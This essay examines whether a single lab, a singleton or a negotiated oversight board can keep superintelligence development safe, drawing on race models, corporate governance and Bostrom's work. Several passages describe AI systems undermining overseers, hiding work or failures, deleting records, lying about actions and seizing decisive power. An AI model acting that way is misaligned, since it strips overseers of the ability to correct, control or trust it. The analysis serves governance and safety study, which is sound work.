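# Can a single lab, a singleton or a negotiated oversight board keep superintelligence development safe?

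## What is to be kept safe, and what an oversight body needs

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, which is roughly the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Several frontier developers, meaning companies or projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time, are now trying to build one. The best known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the people who started this work hoped to make it safe by settling in advance who would be in charge. Their plans differ, but each must ensure that someone can refuse to go ahead when a developer believes its model may be dangerous and its rivals are close behind.

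Something near that moment has already come. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI declared that its model Astra had reached the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The label comes from OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. So OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided what followed from them, during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards and later held back the next version, so a developer can sometimes restrain itself. It is much less clear whether it would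 still do so if that meant losing its lead or its next round of funding.

### Two dangers

The label on Astra concerned break-ins to computer systems, which a developer can help prevent by limiting who gets access. The dispute over who should be in charge is about two greater dangers.

One danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off a system that pursues aims other than theirs. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says that an agent that has learned to maximise its score may also learn to undermine its overseers, gather resources and hide what it has done. Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI board's safety committee, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next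 year and 15% over the next three. He offers these figures as his own beliefs, with no model behind them.

The other danger is that the people who control the system use it to seize power, even if it works as intended. A general who plans a coup normally needs thousands of people to go along, and some of them refuse or talk. He would need far fewer if a system could do their work. Protecting against one danger can make the other worse. If a single careful group ran all development, it would have no rivals to race and could take its time learning to control the system, but it would also have a better means of seizing power than anyone has had before. A plan therefore has to restrain the people who control the system as well as the system itself.

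In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treats loss of control as a matter of developers' conduct more than of luck. He argues that it depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Most of what follows concerns requiring developers to hold a model back.

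### AI that helps to build AI

The question has grown urgent because developers now report that AI does part of the work of building AI. In a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company based this on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on November 17, classes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first externally released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, according to passages reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's chief executive,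 Sundar Pichai, told investors on October 28 that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, at least according to *2027*, a post in the personal newsletter therandomarchivist. Christiano notes that OpenAI has also predicted that the means to fully automate AI research might exist within 18 months. As Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each round of this cycle shortens the time that anyone, including an overseer, has to check a model before it helps to build the next.

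One outside group, the Berkeley AI risk nonprofit METR, has tested such a claim. It spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 times the earlier one, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included in the comparison.

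*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the sceptical view. The writer wants humans to keep practical control over AI development and supports laws to secure it. But the writer also thinks that fear of self-improvement has become unfocused and may lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. Other sceptics mentioned in the essay point to gaps in METR's public evidence, or suspect that Anthropic's spending on computing explains the gains. METR is confident that growth in computing does not explain them. The sceptic and those who are alarmed disagree about how soon and how fast self-improvement will happen, but they agree that humans should be able to stop it.

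### Who can decide what in a company

No one in an ordinary US company has the job of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build. The power to act on such a judgement is split among several parties.

| Who | Formal rights | Other leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Elect directors and usually remove them; vote on mergers and on changes to the company's charter | Sell their shares; sue |
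| Directors | Hire and dismiss the chief executive; approve major spending and deals | Call for reports; resign in public |
| Chief executive | Runs the company day to day: training runs, release dates, hiring | Controls most of what the directors hear |
| Parent company | As owner of the shares, replaces the subsidiary's directors | Sets the budget; often owns the computers |
| Key staff | None, unless they hold shares | Leave together; join a rival; warn the public |
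| Investors and lenders | Whatever their contracts give, such as a board seat or consent to a sale | Refuse the next round of money |
| Computing suppliers | Whatever their contracts give | Delay or withhold capacity |

In the upper rows, each party can remove the one below it. Shareholders can dismiss directors, and directors can dismiss the chief executive. A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can replace its whole board at any time, unless the parent has signed a contract not to. Someone must then be willing to enforce that contract against a much richer opponent. Some companies also issue shares with extra votes, so a founder may own a small part of the company and still outvote everyone else.

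Staff and suppliers have no vote on a release but can still decide the outcome. A frontier developer that loses its chips or funding stops, whatever its board wants. Staff may threaten to quit over a reckless release, or over a halt that would wipe out the value of their shares. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff leverage may not last once it can, because a chief executive will have less to fear from resignations.

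Some developers have changed their directors' duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This legal form protects a board that gives up profit for safety but does little to compel a board to do so. Under the law of Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce the duty, so members of the public who could be harmed have no way to enforce it in court.

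Other developers have added an oversight body, which is any board, committee, panel or trust meant to check the people who run a developer. Its strongest possible tool is a veto, the formal right to stop a training run, a release or a sale. A body may hold a veto over one of these and have no say in the others. Automated research has widened that gap, because a model that a company never sells can still help build its successor, and a veto over releases does not cover it. Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 take this into account. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as products for sale.

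### Four conditions

The later sections test each arrangement against four conditions: information, authority, independence and staying power. This is a working test made for this comparison, not one taken from a statute or industry standard.

Information means that the body learns of the danger in time. METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard this is even with a cooperative company. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came sixteen weeks after July 15. If research was running at double speed, about 32 weeks of progress at the old rate took place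 in that time. Anthropic presumably heard of METR's doubts before the public did, but an overseer who relied on published reports would have been far behind.

The public also saw much less than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defends the redactions, saying the material is commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and it will apply to nearly every case, because the facts an overseer needs most are also valuable to rivals. A body inside the company can read this material, but it depends on what the executives send unless it has its own staff and the right to question employees.

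Authority means that the body can stop the work. This depends on what its veto covers and on whether a training run needs its approval to begin. If approval is required, late reports and postponed meetings hold up the run instead of letting it continue until the body objects. The body's authority must also extend to the computing cluster, because an order to halt achieves little if the engineers who operate the cluster answer to someone else.

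An oversight body is independent when it does not gain from continued development. Shares are the most obvious obstacle. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion; an overseer who held one ten-thousandth of a company worth that much would have $125 million at stake in the decision. Salaries, friendships and a sincere belief that one's own company is the careful one also bias overseers towards continuing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei himself as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Independent overseers tend to be less informed, however, because the people who understand a new model best are usually employees with shares in the company, and a complete outsider may need months to catch up with them.

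The last condition, staying power, is that the body survives its first unpopular decision. This depends on who can dismiss its members, rewrite its charter, cut its budget or sell the company without its consent, and how quickly. Founders who want such a body to last need a credible commitment from the owner, meaning a promise that others can rely on because the owner either cannot break it or would lose a lot by doing so. Staying power is the hardest of the four conditions to judge from outside in advance, because a body that has never refused anything has not shown whether it can.

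In this invented case, three of these hold and the body still fails. A large technology group owns a developer called Larkmoor and has agreed to a safety panel of five members, who draw a fixed fee and own no shares. Larkmoor's engineers report to the panel directly, and the panel must consent to every training run and release. On March 3, tests show that a new model hides failed work from its supervisors. The panel hears within two days and votes to stop. On March 20, a rival releases a comparable model. Larkmoor's largest customer asks for a date, and forty engineers have offers from elsewhere. The agreement lets the group change the panel's membership on thirty days' notice, under a clause the lawyers wrote for members who fell ill. Without breaking any rule, the group gives notice on April 2, names three new members on May 2, and releases the model by the end of that week.

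If Larkmoor's panel had lacked information instead, there would have been no vote, no quarrel and probably no news story. This skews the historical evidence, because outsiders hear about overseers whom owners removed, but seldom about overseers who did not refuse something because nobody told them about it.

An oversight body that met all four conditions could still judge badly, stopping a harmless model or letting a dangerous one through. Its veto would also bind only one developer while the others carried on. And a body that nobody could mislead, overrule, tempt or dismiss would itself hold a great deal of power, which brings back the second danger.

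### The arrangements

Several of the plans try to remove the rivals. The most general is Bostrom's singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can enforce its decisions and prevent challenges to itself. Under the single-lab plan, one careful laboratory builds superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to take its time. Under the single-project plan, one state-run or international programme would replace competing developers.

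Other plans leave the competitors in place and put a check on each company. DeepMind's founders sought a negotiated committee, an oversight body whose powers come from an agreement with the company's owner or buyer, in this case Google. Buyers have also offered advisory panels and guarantees. OpenAI has a nonprofit board with a safety committee, and Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Companies have also made promises about their own conduct and relied on trusted insiders to keep them. The remaining proposal is a set of common rules that would bind rival developers.

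## How competition between developers reduces safety

All of these arrangements respond to competitive pressure, meaning the money, staff, status or national power that a developer loses by being more cautious than its rivals. Under enough pressure, a developer may release a system that it would have held back without rivals, even if everyone in the race would prefer to go slowly and a disaster would ruin them all. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models to work out when this happens. The probabilities in these models depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts for any company. But the models are useful for finding the assumptions behind the argument that competition reduces safety, and several of those assumptions are disputed.

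### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability c, its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

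A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes the disaster. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster if e is 1.

In the model, a team with no rivals builds first no matter how cautious it is. Its expected payoff is s, so it chooses full safety (s = 1) and nothing goes wrong.

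Now suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by D, and the leader has chosen some safety level s. The second team can do one of two things:

- If it stays behind, the leader's project succeeds with probability s, and the second team can expect s(1 − e).
- If it overtakes, it has to close the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins and can expect almost s − D.

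The second team is better off overtaking only if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as D/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If it were any safer, it would lose the race to a team that takes fewer precautions. So it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

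With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level (s) of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader stays ahead in both cases, and it gives up most of its precautions only because the second team could overtake it.

Both teams would do better if they took full precautions. At enmity 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the second team 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 under full precautions. But if the leader took full precautions, the second team could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this, so it won't take full precautions unless the teams can trust each other to take them.

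### More rivals, more enmity, more knowledge

To average over many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by dropping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
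|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams never makes the race to build superintelligence safer, and adding more teams usually makes it more dangerous. More teams can make the race safer when success depends heavily on skill and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take safety risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

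Surprisingly, knowing how close its rivals are can make a team less careful. A team that doesn't know gains little by trimming its precautions, because its rivals could be far ahead or far behind and a little extra speed will probably not change who wins. If it learns that a rival is right behind, the same extra speed may decide the race. Learning that it has a comfortable lead can make a team more careful, unless it was already taking full precautions.

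### What rivals should know about each other

That result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a decisiveness setting, which controls how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. When luck plays no part, the same D/e rule holds. With more luck, a team gains less by cutting corners against a close rival, while learning that the gap is wide still leads both sides to take fewer risks. In the model, making everyone's capability public is then safer than leaving each side to guess, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

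Historical cases from Emery-Xu and colleagues show how badly rivals can misjudge each other. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the United States hurried because the launch of Sputnik made it public that the Soviet Union was further along than Washington had thought. The cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence for it.

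Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose its safety level only once. Real developers choose again with every model and can react to what a rival did last time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Each can keep to a safe pace as long as it sees the other doing so, and race if it sees the other speed up. The threat of a race restrains both firms only if each can quickly detect when the other speeds up. A firm that can hide its progress in unreleased models can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer the delay, the more it gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want more transparency about internal models and suggest that outside evaluators could provide it.

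In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), no laboratory could get ahead if all of them published their research findings immediately, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. He adds that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

Whether openness helps depends on what becomes public. News that a rival is close may make a developer hurry, while news that the rival is keeping to a slow pace gives it a reason to go slowly too. Developers can more easily learn that a rival is close, since anyone can test a released model. It is much harder to learn what a rival is doing internally, as the delay before METR's review of Anthropic suggests.

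### The runner-up

Under the D/e rule, a race is most dangerous when it is neck and neck. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) partly disagree in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state waits unless it catches up, so the risk rises as the gap closes. But a capable and very hostile state that is some way behind will deploy early, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it has less reason to take that risk, and the shared risk falls. This matters for any plan that depends on a long lead, because the lead might make the leader more careful but the runner-up less careful.

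People behave a little like this in the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a repeated game. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps forward and earned more immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

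Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, which provide weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. Players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. In the game, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

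### When fear of disaster is enough

If a disaster would ruin every developer, self-interest alone might slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh work out when it would. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Call the risk from racing λ. There are three cases:

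- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms do better by racing together than by keeping to the safe pace, and they race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so constant racing is no longer stable.
- In between, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ = 0.9, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the safe pace until the rival catches up, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The leader therefore keeps racing, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

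*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether fear of disaster will restrain developers. Waiting does not protect a developer, because it still suffers the catastrophe if its rival goes ahead and fails. If the winner also takes everything, even an enormous possible loss may not stop the race. The two papers differ mainly over whether a rival would respond to a pause by pausing too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it may, and a cautious developer then gains more than a few extra months of safety.

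That sort of mutual restraint is presumably harder with more firms, and Fudenberg and Koh model only two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which they all race, even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them. In their model the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and as more firms share it, more of it goes to speed instead of safety. In Gan's model each laboratory keeps its own computers as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the damage its speed may do, and that share shrinks as more laboratories join.

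### What the winner gets

How hard developers race depends heavily on how much more the winner gets than the others. Gan tries to quantify this using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three laboratories go from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then sets the value of arriving early so that the laboratories would choose full speed.

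| Case in Gan's model | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 | 75% |
| An early arrival helps half as much | 29 | 49% |
| An early arrival does not help at all | 55 | 12% |
| All keep to one jointly chosen pace | 69 | 6% |

Gan calls these numbers illustrative. He chose the strength of the contest to produce the racing speed, so they are not evidence that real developers race for the prize. They do show how much the danger depends on the prize if developers race for it. If customers could easily switch to a better AI model later, arriving early would be less valuable, and in Gan's model that alone prevents a good deal of the danger.

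The first developer might not win everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that several developers might succeed at nearly the same time, or that spying and independent discovery might prevent any of them from keeping a monopoly. Nobody knows who will win, so even today's leaders may expect to lose from an uncontrolled race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which reduces what a developer can hope to gain from it.

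The best counterargument is that AI is starting to help build AI, so a small lead might grow instead of fading. Developers may also come to believe this only late in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe something similar with the atomic bomb. Physicists published important results on nuclear fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was practical, but American scientists began to conceal their work around 1940, as success began to look likely. A developer's relaxed behaviour while superintelligence still seems distant may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave near the end.

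### What safety costs

Some precautions do not slow a developer down, although the argument so far assumes that they do. Training a model to follow instructions and report its mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong's model on the forum LessWrong, objected that a team may have to be safe in at least some respects for its AI to work in the real world.

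The objection is right, but it narrows the argument more than it refutes it. If a precaution helps a team win, every team will take it without outside pressure. The argument still applies to precautions that use up time or computing power, such as a month of extra tests, a halt to a training run, or a decision not to use a new model for research, and the s in the model can stand for these alone. The dispute is over how much they matter. If precautions that take little of either are enough to prevent a disaster, racing does little harm.

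Slowing down helps in Gan's model because safety researchers use the extra time to keep learning, and what they learn makes every later AI system less dangerous. If they learned nothing, a delay would only add months of living with dangerous systems, and would not be worthwhile even if every laboratory agreed to it. Someone who thinks researchers can learn about advanced systems only by building them therefore has a reason to go faster that the arguments about rivalry do not rebut.

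Some testimony suggests that speed and safety conflict in practice. *Strategic Preemption* cites prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, saying that release dates were taking precedence over safety. They were in a position to know, but their accounts don't include an estimate of how many months proper precautions would have taken, which is needed to apply the models.

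Developers can offset the benefit of better safety research by going faster. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not also raise the share they devote to making their models more capable from 50% to 75%. Stafford and colleagues find that making a risky technology safer can even increase the total risk, if it persuades states to deploy a version they would otherwise not have deployed.

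### Customers, courts and reputation

Competition can also reward safety. A company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts loses money if the agent deletes records or lies about what it has done, so it will pay more for an agent that does neither and avoid developers with a bad record. Injured people can sue, insurers can raise their prices, and good engineers may not want to work for a firm known for accidents. If these pressures are strong, a cautious laboratory can take business from a reckless one. Competition may then produce safer products than a monopoly would, because a monopoly's customers have nowhere else to go.

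*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that a race can distort how companies weigh these incentives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could happen. One company cuts its safety testing, the others match it, and they all end up spending less on safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same.

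Market pressure works best on faults that customers notice and that happen often enough to damage a developer's reputation. Customers may get no warning of a loss of control, because a model might behave well for all of them until it happens. A model that a developer uses only for its own research has no customers. Most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the company responsible. Liability is also a limited deterrent, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a large enough disaster might leave no court to award damages. A developer may therefore face strong commercial pressure to make its product reliable but almost none to prevent the worst outcomes.

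Insurance might close part of that gap, because developers pay premiums before anything goes wrong. One of the anonymous experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police each other, share safety research and set minimum standards. Each member would have a financial reason to care whether the others were careless. This would work only if the insurer could inspect its members' unreleased models and members couldn't leave when they disliked its findings.

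## The argument for a singleton

Mutual insurance would leave the competing developers in place and give them a reason to watch each other. A far more drastic remedy is a singleton, a world in which nobody is in a position to compete. Bostrom named the idea and was writing about it years before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom takes the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. *Superintelligence* shortens the definition to a world order with "only one effective agency" at the top.

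Bostrom emphasizes that every singleton, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by going ahead. The race between AI developers is one such problem, and Bostrom's own examples include arms races and a future scramble to colonise space.

### What counts as a singleton

No one can overrule or defy a singleton, so the definition excludes several things that people might confuse with one. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI still answers to courts and tax authorities. A laboratory that is a year ahead may lose its lead the year after. A dominant state may be unable to compel a rival that has nuclear weapons. Used loosely, "a singleton effort" may mean only that one group builds the technology. That leaves open who would be in charge, since a government could close the group.

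A singleton need not be a government. Bostrom would also count a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code, if people everywhere adopted it, enforced it on each other and acted together because of it. A singleton could contain a great many people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, a singleton requires humanity as a whole to behave roughly like one coherent agent.

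| Case | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|
| World democracy | Yes, if the elected government can enforce its laws everywhere and defeat any breakaway. No, if member states keep armies that could defy it, or if independent colonies exist in space. |
| Enforced treaty | Usually not. A treaty that bans large training runs leaves taxes and territory to the states, and they may be able to withdraw. It becomes one only if nobody can leave and it directs world affairs much more widely. |
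| One AI system | Yes, if no person, state or other AI can threaten it or block its plans. Being the only superintelligence is not enough if a government can still cut off its power. |
| One company with a large lead | No, as long as a state can regulate or seize it. It could become one by using its lead to stop others from catching up and to defy governments. |

### Five premises

The case for a singleton as a way to make superintelligence safe rests on five premises:

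1. Developers who compete to build superintelligence cut back on precautions.
2. A singleton would end that competition.
3. Without competitors, the singleton would use the extra time to make superintelligence safe.
4. People can form a singleton without causing a disaster on the way.
5. Once formed, it would govern well and remain open to correction.

Bostrom does not present the argument in this form or endorse all of it. He writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that solving coordination problems is one reason to favour a good one.

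The claim that a singleton would end competition is mainly conceptual, because it nearly follows from the definition. Whether competitors cut corners, whether an unhurried authority would be careful, and whether anyone could set up a singleton peacefully are empirical questions, and there has never been a singleton to study. The claim about good government is also partly moral, because people disagree about what good government is, and a singleton could decide the question for everyone.

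The first premise faces the same objections as the race models, namely that customers may reward safety and that some precautions help a developer win. The reply was that neither protects much against rare catastrophes or dangerous internal research. But a singleton is such a drastic remedy that it needs more than some corner-cutting to justify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a singleton has an 80% chance of forming without disaster, then a 90% chance of building superintelligence safely, then a 70% chance of remaining decent. The chance that all three go well is about 50%, so the chance of failure is also about 50%. In Gan's illustrative model, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, but the figure falls to 6% when three separate laboratories keep to a jointly chosen pace. The comparison is rough, since Gan's model does not cover misrule, but a defender of the singleton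 has to show that milder forms of coordination would fail.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A singleton might come about gradually, by agreement, but much of the writing on AI has assumed a faster route, in which one project gets so far ahead that it can impose its will. Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to one chapter of his book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage is relative to what others have, so technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a state that can destroy its enemies may still be unable to survive their retaliation.

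Whether a modest lead becomes decisive depends mostly on the speed of progress. Suppose two projects follow the same path, three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the runner-up. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Grace notes that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead, so ordinary gaps could matter enormously if AI began to improve itself very quickly. They would matter less if ideas leaked, or if a government seized the winner's gains. Even a brilliant system would also need time to turn its capability into power, for example by building factories or weapons.

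In a guest note to Grace's guide, Christiano argued that such an outcome was unlikely. New technologies usually spread, because inventors earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. A small group that keeps its invention to itself tends to fall behind, because the rest of the world does more research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world.

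One commenter replied that the team would not have to outproduce everybody, because it might need to overpower only the world's armies, or it could steal what others made. Christiano answered that a thousandfold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it rob them. Budgets have grown since then, which weakens his estimate, because a project that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same scale. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he doubted that progress would be so abrupt.

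Grace adds that AI systems could together become far more capable than humanity without anyone gaining such an advantage. If a developer sells copies to thousands of organisations, each copy may work for a different owner.

The holder of a decisive advantage might also not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* relays Bostrom's explanation that much of what restrains people need not restrain a machine. For example, most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued twice the resources exactly twice as much would take that bet at any odds better than even.

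The American case probably doesn't tell us much, though. Another commenter on Grace's guide pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few bombs might not have defeated it. If so, the United States never had a decisive advantage to forgo. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* holds that if several groups have such an advantage one after another, one of them will probably use it to entrench itself.

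In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would eventually form a singleton. On Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), forecasters put the chance at 33%, though only 59 people had taken part and the question may not resolve until 2050.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People also want an authority above states for reasons other than the race between AI developers. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

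The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which resembles the present world, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

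One kind of black ball would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, as if a person could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Another would give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, even though they would all prefer that nobody did. Bostrom names AI as a possible source of the second kind. One careful state can do little alone, because the danger comes from what the others do. An authority that could forbid all states to use the technology destructively would solve the problem, but he doubts that states could improvise one in time. Decades of effort during the Cold War achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although both sides accepted that the danger was real.

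This supports something weaker than a singleton. The authority would need to settle the few disputes that could end in devastation, and could leave taxes and most other matters to states. Bostrom adds that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

If the technology were easy to use, controlling states would not be enough, and governments would have to watch individuals. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total. The same system would help a tyrant detect any opposition.

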